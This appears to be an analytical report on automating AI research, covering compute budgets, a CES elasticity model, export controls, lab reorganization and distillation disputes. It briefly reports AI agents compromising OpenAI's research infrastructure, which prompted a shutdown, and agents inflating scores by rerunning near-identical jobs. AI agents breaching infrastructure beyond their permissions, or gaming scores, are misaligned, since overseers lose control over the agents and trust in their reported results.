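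The leading labs' spending has kept rising in 2026. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and had reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter. The labs have so far been able to raise this much money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic paid for a $50 billion buildout, largely with debt, and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. The labs also have plenty of compute left to buy, since Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI chips.

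Chinese developers have less income to borrow against than American ones. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between the two countries' largest data centers is similar. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The capacity of a single site limits how big a single training run can be, though it is a poor measure of a country's total capacity.

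Followers can get more out of their compute through methods such as distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

### Why compute may become the scarce input

Until recently, a laboratory's research depended on people and chips, and people were slow to hire. Staff numbers at frontier developers grew two- or threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Companies can now get some of that labour from AI agents by running more chips. Jason Li of Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li also estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If research labour becomes that plentiful, experiments may limit the pace of research.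 Agents and experiments also compete for the same chips, so each additional agent leaves slightly less computing power for experiments.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, and enough extra compute to run them all. That is a 900-fold increase in research labour. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of jobs waiting for chips.

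They also described ways around it. AI researchers could catch subtle bugs, stop unpromising runs early and test more ideas on small models, where writing the code often costs more than running it. But some techniques fail on small models and work on large ones. One interviewee said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works with GPT-3. The five came from the interviewers' own contacts and spoke in March 2024, before agents did much research, so their range is best read as informed guesswork.

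Economists put the same question into a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

research effort = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Compute here means research compute, and γ is its weight. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of labour to compute by σ percent. When σ is below one, the two are complements and the scarcer input limits the result. When σ is above one, they are substitutes, and enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes compute^γ × labour^(1−γ), which with equal weights is Cotra's simple model.

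Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and a laboratory starts with one unit of each. Its agents then raise its labour to 100 units while its compute stays the same. With σ at 0.5, the exponents inside the bracket become −1, and research effort is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. More labour could never raise it above 2. With σ at 2, the exponents become one half, and research effort is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. The last column shows the result if the laboratory then doubles its compute as well.

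| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 100 times the labour, twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 33 |

The prospects of a follower with excellent agents and few chips depend almost entirely on which row is right. In the top row, its agents barely help, and a rival with twice the compute does twice the research. In the bottom row, the same rival does less than 10 percent more.

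### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. As compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade, the firms' ratios of research compute to staff rose a great deal. This gave an estimated elasticity of 2.58, well into the range where labour and compute are substitutes.

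Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, which they calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. They did this because researchers at a frontier company often have to test an idea on something close to the size of the current best model, and each test needed more chips as those models grew. By this measure, the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages, and firms had gone on paying it. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at an elasticity of zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

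Neither estimate is very reliable, because both use 27 observations, one per firm per year, and the headcounts include product and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second version still describes the work more realistically, judging by what Forethought's researchers said about large runs. But those researchers also expected gains from cleverer experiments, which an elasticity of zero rules out. An elasticity somewhat below one would fit their answers better than either estimate.

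Whitfill and Wu co-wrote Cunningham's later paper, which lists their earlier result as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could settle the question by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper way would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No company has published such a survey. In a separate note, Whitfill and Cunningham review several possible bottlenecks, including experiments, data and training compute, and find overwhelming evidence for none of them.

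Company accounts offer another way to estimate how much extra labour adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a firm divides its budget well, an input's share of research spending indicates how much a little more of it would help. If staff take a third of the budget, 1 percent more labour should yield about a third of a percent more research effort, which corresponds to an exponent of one third. In the 2025 accounts, staff made up 25 percent of combined spending on staff and R&D compute at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai. At Anthropic the share was at most 41 percent, counting its other costs as staff. Cotra and Tadepalli both gave labour an exponent of about a half. With an exponent of one third, doubling research output on fixed compute would take eight times the labour instead of four. However, the accounts count the cost of running agents as compute, although agents do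 the work of labour, so labour's true share is higher than these figures and rising.

Even a company with plenty of chips faces other limits, because agents working in parallel partly repeat one another's work and people still do some tasks that agents cannot. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both effects but leaves out experiment compute, so its results hold only where chips are not the constraint. Algorithmic progress may also favour developers with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm brings no benefit until its owner has enough compute to use it.

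### Trying the method and using it at the frontier

The cost of running an AI researcher of a given ability is falling very fast. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) compare this with DNA sequencing, whose price fell about a quarter as fast. In one of the paper's examples, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than the average, from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

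None of the five benchmarks measures AI research, and cheap models often do better on benchmarks than on messier work, so the 13-fold figure is probably too optimistic for research agents. But costs are almost certainly still falling. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a cheap but complete version of the method. The program gives an AI agent a short script that trains a small language model on one chip. The agent edits the script, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the model predicts text better, and starts again. That allows about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred a night. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for renting a chip, a night's chip time would cost $12 to $24,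 plus the fee for the agent's model.

The same hourly price gives a rough idea of the costs in between. Epoch's test of whether models could invent a training method gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours, and the two Chinese companies' accounts show how much a follower spends on R&D compute in a year.

| Aim | Approximate cost of compute |
|---|---|
| Try the method on a small model for one night | $12 to $24 |
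| Give one model a real research problem | $4,500 to $9,000 |
| Run a follower's research for a year | $190 million (MiniMax) to $370 million (Z.ai), 2025 |
| Run a frontier developer's research for a year | $4.1 billion (Anthropic), 2025 |

The first two rows leave out the agent's fees. A university department can afford either. It would learn how to set agents up and which tasks they get wrong, and it might find real improvements to small models, but it would not learn whether those improvements still work at a thousand times the scale. A frontier developer uses most of its research compute to find that out.

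Falling prices help far less with the bottom row, because frontier developers keep moving to more capable models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of running the newest models rose even as the price of any fixed level of performance fell. Usage has grown even faster. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the large cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects this year, and that was still not enough to meet demand. Experiments are also getting bigger, and in Whitfill and Wu's data the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages even though the price of compute fell sharply. If Tadepalli is right that productive researchers attract more compute, cheap agents may even make frontier research more expensive.

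### How export controls change the price

American export controls also raise the cost of compute for Chinese developers by restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A company that cannot buy the best foreign chips can use domestic ones, buy smuggled ones or rent time on chips elsewhere.

Chinese chips carry a clear premium. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Inner Mongolian site provides the equivalent of 81,000 H100s at a capital cost of $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 each. By Epoch AI's figures, the data center that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, provides the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s for $35 billion, or $50,000 each. The Chinese site therefore costs nearly 60 percent more per unit of computing power, though two sites are too few to establish a market price. The comparison also leaves out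 software, which is another disadvantage of the Chinese chips. Epoch AI describes their software as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

In China, getting enough AI chips is a harder problem than paying for them. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Even if it smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply in 2028, its chip output that year would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. Smuggling finished chips can help a single company more than it helps the country, since a few tens of thousands would matter a great deal to a developer the size of MiniMax.

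A change in US policy could alter China's chip supply much faster than smuggling can. According to an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, if the United States let Nvidia sell China three million H200s, a more powerful successor to the H100, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The analysis makes a case for keeping the controls, and its forecast of Huawei's output is pessimistic, but the size of the effect explains why both governments care so much about a single model of chip.

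Renting is the simplest way around a shortage of hardware, because a customer can use chips abroad without importing them. MiniMax uses only cloud services for its R&D compute, and Z.ai relies mainly on outside suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how Chinese companies use this compute unless cloud providers have to check who their customers are. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Washington close gaps in the chip controls, tighten those on chip-making equipment and track where American chips are sold. Such measures would raise the cost of the thousands of chips that a serious follower needs, but would hardly affect anyone trying the method on one chip.

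The controls may also matter less with time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory factories expand. Nvidia's chips will also get more computing power out of each unit of memory, which will offset part of Huawei's gain. Epoch thinks the gap in computing power is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less sure about later years.

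## What a research organization must change to use it

A laboratory that has the money and the chips still has to reorganize its work before agents raise its research output. Companies keep most of the details of that change private. The Time article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) called a report on how companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing self-improving AI "a rare look". The main first-hand evidence is the companies' own accounts, Anthropic's from June and OpenAI's from September. Both companies sell agents and have a reason to make them look good, so the problems they admit to are probably the most reliable part of these accounts.

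### Code that agents can run and scores they cannot fake

An agent helps most when it can run the code it writes. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting snippets for an engineer to paste in. The models also got better over that period, so the ability to run code was not the only cause.

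An AI agent can troubleshoot training jobs quickly only if it can inspect them and change their settings on its own. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this normally takes two or three days. In a laboratory where every job needs a form or a particular colleague's help, the same agent would spend most of its time waiting.

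Agents also need a score that shows whether a change helped. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it is a poor guide to speedups in real training runs.

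In April 2026 Anthropic published a harder case, in which agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A high score on a small test is a reason to run a larger one, which someone also has to design.

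Scores can also mislead, as they did in Epoch AI's test when two models kept rerunning near-identical jobs. If the scores of identical runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average beat the true figure by about 1.5 points, and the best of a hundred by about 2.5. An agent that runs a hundred experiments a night will therefore find an apparent gain of about 2.5 points even if none of its ideas works. Before the agents start, a laboratory should set up a process that reruns the best-scoring experiment several times, scores it on data the agent has never seen and counts the attempts.

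### Budgets and permissions

By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent compute a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. The larger figure is about five times the salary of a junior research scientist there, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices. Few research groups are used to letting one person spend that much, and they will need rules for who may do so. The rules will also have to cover chips for experiments. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, partly because the company had more compute.

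Agents with broad access can do damage. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service it used to run training programs in containers, which are sealed-off environments. It then restored the service with many more restrictions, and the compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. On August 7, OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security environments after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but increased use of other models made up about 85 percent of the loss.

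Adding security late disrupted OpenAI's work for weeks. A large company can move its researchers to other models during such a disruption, which a start-up with one model cannot do.

A simple first step is to write what *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls a permission list, a record of which actions AI systems may take on their own and which need a person's approval or review. Writing one forces each team to say what its agents are allowed to do, which many teams may never have settled.

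### Where the bottlenecks moved

Agents speed up some steps of research and leave others as they were. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the resulting limit. If agents do a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If writing code and running experiments take 80 percent of a researcher's time, and agents make this part ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 3.6 times faster. The rest of the work, which used to take 20 percent of the researcher's time, now takes 71 percent. Even infinitely fast agents could not make the whole job more than five times faster.

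This is one reason to doubt a poll of 130 research staff that Anthropic ran in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if the parts of the job that AI does not help with, such as meetings and deciding what to do, used to take less than a quarter of the time. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research reasons that if the figure were right, Anthropic would be as happy with Mythos Preview as with no AI and a technical staff who each did four hours of work in every hour. Redwood Research thinks a gain of that size very unlikely. Anthropic also expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

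Code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once staff were producing more code than people could read. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. A reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may miss the same problems the writer missed. The extra code also strains shared systems. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion code commits (saved changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

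Choosing what to work on is the other bottleneck. Anthropic reports that it now has far more ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue. To find out whether models could help choose, it picked 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

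That comparison favors the models, because the researchers had already gone wrong. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models could help catch a researcher's mistakes, but they would be a poor substitute for one who is choosing well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

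The same people also have to manage the agents. A growing number of OpenAI's researchers run four or more at once. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) forecast that each leading lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of them AI systems. Directing even a few dozen agents is more like running a department than doing research. A researcher has to describe tasks clearly, notice when an agent has gone off course and decide which of many results are worth an hour of study.

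For a year, Anthropic's staff have needed to correct agents less often. By May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, though a Claude judge decided what counted as success. Some staff find working this way disorienting. One described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another missed the small favours, such as help with a script, that used to keep colleagues aware of one another. Those favours probably also passed on know-how, so a laboratory that loses them may need to replace them deliberately.

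### An established lab, a start-up and a government laboratory

Horowitz's three indicators of organizational capital (how narrowly an organization defines its task, how much it experiments and how old it is) give a rough idea of which organizations will find these changes easiest.

An established lab has hundreds of researchers and a large codebase that predates agents. If it sees its task as writing excellent training code, agents threaten the skills that gave its senior people their standing, but if it sees its task as producing better models, agents are another tool. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to take the second view. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months, and the median OpenAI researcher now works with agents every day. Anthropic (founded in 2021) and OpenAI (2015) are also fairly young, as the theory would predict. But they build the agents, get them first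 and can fix what annoys them, so their success is weak evidence that youth matters.

Horowitz measures experimentation by research budgets. For companies whose whole business is research, a better measure would be how much a lab experiments on its own methods. Anthropic does a fair amount of this. For example, it has replayed research sessions and tested the review tool on old bugs. A lab that spends billions on models but has never compared two ways of working would rate highly on Horowitz's measure and still be slow to adopt automated research.

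A start-up has few old habits to undo and can organize its code for agents from the first day, so by Horowitz's indicators it should do very well. But the indicators measure the ability to change, and some of what a laboratory needs takes years to accumulate, such as trusted tests, records of failed experiments and people who have seen large training runs go wrong. A start-up can hire a few of those people. It probably also has no security team and nobody free to review what the agents produce, and it can afford fewer experiments on its methods.

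Government laboratories seem the least prepared to use automated AI research, although they have long experience of strict access control and formal review, which OpenAI had to strengthen quickly. Many are old (Los Alamos dates from 1943), their missions are often narrow, and approval for new software can take a long time. A laboratory whose network has no internet connection cannot use a rented model unless the seller installs a copy on that network. A government can also create a new body instead of reforming an old one, as Britain did in 2023 with the institute that became AISI, although AISI tests AI models and does not build frontier ones.

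### Whether agents lower the barrier or raise it

Agents replace some of the staff that newcomers struggle to hire, and a team of ten can rent them. At OpenAI, researchers now post less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, and as far as the company knows, they have not moved their questions to another channel run by people. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

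The skill of directing agents is also spreading beyond the labs. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people. Users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The next-step test is another reason to expect the barrier to fall. If models mostly improve on people's poor decisions, mediocre researchers have more to gain from them than excellent ones.

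A sceptic could reply that OpenAI's agents are troubleshooting systems that OpenAI's engineers had already built, and that a newcomer would first need comparable systems of its own. Open-source training code provides part of what a newcomer needs, but probably much less of it for training on thousands of chips.

The more serious argument for a higher barrier is that once everyone can rent help with code, the quality of research depends more on evaluation, review and the choice of problems, which are harder to buy. Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organization has. People have mostly learned to judge experiments by running a lot of them, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors. A newcomer that starts with agents might never acquire that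 understanding, but established labs could lose it too, which would shrink their advantage.

Followers also cannot read about the leaders' solutions. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is probably the part a rival would most like to see. METR says some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they protect. Followers may also lose access to the best agents. *AI Isn't Just Improving* summarises interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 17 of whom expected advanced coding or AI research systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments.

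The evidence so far suggests that agents have lowered the barrier to catching up more than the barrier to leading. Agents do best when they have a clear score, and a follower reproducing a known result has a target that makes automatic scoring much easier. A leader looking for something new has no such target, and agents did badly when Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues gave them that kind of problem. The leaders' advantage in choosing and checking would shrink if models learned to do both well, but only if the developers sold those models to everyone else.

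### What evidence would settle it

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to measure the extent of automation inside AI companies and its effects on AI progress and human oversight. Four of them would also help show whether the barrier is rising or falling.

| Metric | If agents lower the barrier | If agents raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments comparing people, agents and mixed teams | Agents narrow the gap between novices and experts | Agents widen it |
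| How researchers spend their time | Checking takes a steady or shrinking share | Checking takes a growing share |
| Defects in AI-written code and analyses, by level of review | Lightly reviewed work is nearly as sound as the rest | Defects rise steeply when review is light |
| Researcher headcount and spread of performance | Small teams of ordinary researchers keep up | A few people account for more and more of the results |

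The comparison experiments would be the most direct test. Chan and colleagues list the dependence of their results on participants' expertise as a limitation, but these experiments would vary expertise deliberately. A researcher would give the same task to experienced and inexperienced people, half of each group with agents and half without. If the gap between experienced and inexperienced people is smaller with agents, the barrier has fallen for that kind of task. The task would have to include choosing a direction and judging the results, or the experiment would cover only the part of research that agents already do well.

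Staff surveys are easier to run but give much weaker evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the sample size, the wording and detail of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Another of the 14 metrics is compute's share of research spending, which is available from company accounts. A rising share could mean that a company is replacing people with agents, but lower salaries alone also raise it. In 2025 the share may well have been higher at MiniMax and Z.ai than at Anthropic, although the two Chinese companies had almost certainly not automated more of their research. The metric is therefore useful only for comparing a company with its own past.

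Chan and colleagues suggest that outside researchers estimate headcounts and compute use from public sources, and that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, possibly publishing them as industry-wide totals. Such totals would hide the difference between leaders and followers. To track whether the barrier is falling, a government would have to report the two groups separately, and it would still lack figures from followers in countries where it cannot require reporting.

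## How methods pass from leading developers to followers

Leaders' knowledge and tools for automating AI research reach followers through ideas, distillation, open-weight models and agents, paid access to the leaders' models, and theft. A route narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. If a developer and a rival with ten times the compute both learn a trick that doubles what a chip can do, the rival still has ten times the effective compute. Epoch AI used this test in April 2026 to judge whether Chinese and open-model developers could keep up with the frontier.

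### Ideas

Ideas spread through papers and researchers who change jobs. The news that something works is the easiest thing to pass on, because rivals then try to repeat it themselves.

Epoch AI gives two examples of developers quickly building their own versions of a leading system. Google DeepMind revealed only the outline of AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but within seven months a small academic team had built a rival called RoseTTAFold. After four weeks of training on 64 chips, it scored about 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Several labs also built their own versions of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic needed about two weeks.

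A follower that learns a method works still does not know which settings make it work or which attempts failed. It has to search for these itself and then train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps advancing. Hiring someone from the leading lab lets the follower skip part of that search. Horowitz would call this direct diffusion, because a person with the know-how passes it on.

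News about automated AI research spreads especially easily because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how much of their work agents do and a fair amount about how they organize it. Computer crime gives a hint of how fast such methods can spread. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI agents that carried out attacks largely on their own. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported the same way of working in every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free software now reproduces much of the setup. Automated research will probably spread more slowly, because a research result is much harder to check than a break-in, which either works or doesn't.

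A leader can publish less, redact what outsiders report and pay its staff enough to stay. Epoch AI guesses that better pay is part of why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions remain there. But once a leader sells a product, followers can see that it works.

Shared ideas help followers keep up but don't favour them much, because leaders benefit too. DeepSeek invented a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO and a memory-saving design called MLA, and the leaders can read about both. Researchers move from academia to rich companies more often than the other way. Some ideas, including the Transformer (the design behind nearly all language models), save more compute for developers that have more of it. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology raised their R&D by 10 percent.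 Market value is a poor stand-in for research output, but an effect of that size would not make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

### What distillation saves

Distillation favours followers more clearly. A follower sends a strong model many prompts and trains its own model to predict the answers. In the original technique, the student model learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word. Companies that sell access to a model do not expose those probabilities, so the modern practice is closer to training on synthetic data, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in the newsletter Interconnects. The teacher can also write practice tasks for the student's reinforcement learning or grade its attempts. A follower that uses a leader's model as a grader gains some of the leader's judgement, which is harder to obtain than code.

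Epoch's best data come from DeepSeek, which distilled its reasoning model R1 into versions of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each word fragment. The AIME and MATH benchmarks cover competition mathematics, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
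| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distilled models lose ability as they get smaller, and how much they lose depends on the test. The 7-billion-parameter model is within five points of its teacher on MATH but 24 points behind on AIME. The compute savings also vary by test. To reach a given score, distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Epoch AI finds that spread suspicious and looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller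 than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

One of these figures counts tokens and the other counts parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Epoch therefore presents its conclusion that distillation reduces compute several-fold as a guess. Epoch would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Benchmarks may also overstate how well distilled models perform in general use.

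A follower still needs a base model, chips to train it and skill in using the teacher model's outputs, which sometimes make the student model worse. It also needs its own reinforcement learning, because in that training a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's attempts cannot replace them. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute. Reinforcement learning matters a good deal for research agents, which must work through many steps and recover from their own mistakes.

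### The dispute over distillation

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security. In February 2026, Google cited one attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the accounts ran through resellers that spread the traffic over many false identities.

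By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven China-based labs, with the largest of these campaigns attributed to Alibaba. The last column shows each count multiplied by the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert assumes.

| Developer accused | Exchanges alleged | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
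| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's fine-tuning data totaled 20 billion tokens. MiniMax and Alibaba therefore had far more than enough data to make a difference, if most of the exchanges went into training. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

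None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusation. In July, a Moonshot employee responded after Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to build K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The employee, Randy Xian, pointed out that Fable 5 went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

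The joke is a good answer to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable 5. It is a weaker answer to the claim that Fable 5 contributed to K3, because distilled data is mostly used in post-training, the last stage of training, and Anthropic had also briefly sold Fable 5 in June. The joke doesn't address the earlier allegations. Anthropic has since alleged that Moonshot used Claude instead of Kimi to answer some of its users' requests and kept the exchanges for training.

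China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and a double standard in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry also asserted that many American companies distil from Chinese models. Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic has done so with DeepSeek's data.

Whether distillation is theft is disputed. Shen reported that several AI experts had argued on X that a model's output has no copyright, and Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and distils its own models. It objects to the use of false accounts and violations of its terms of service, which are easier to prove than theft of intellectual property.

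The copying campaigns Anthropic reported very probably took place. Anthropic is an interested party and outsiders cannot inspect its logs, but it traced some accounts to individual researchers through technical records. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI also accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, which MeriTalk summarised. It is less clear how much the campaigns helped. Lambert, writing in February, did not think them crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training. Kratsios, whose April memo accused China of industrial-scale copying, conceded that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

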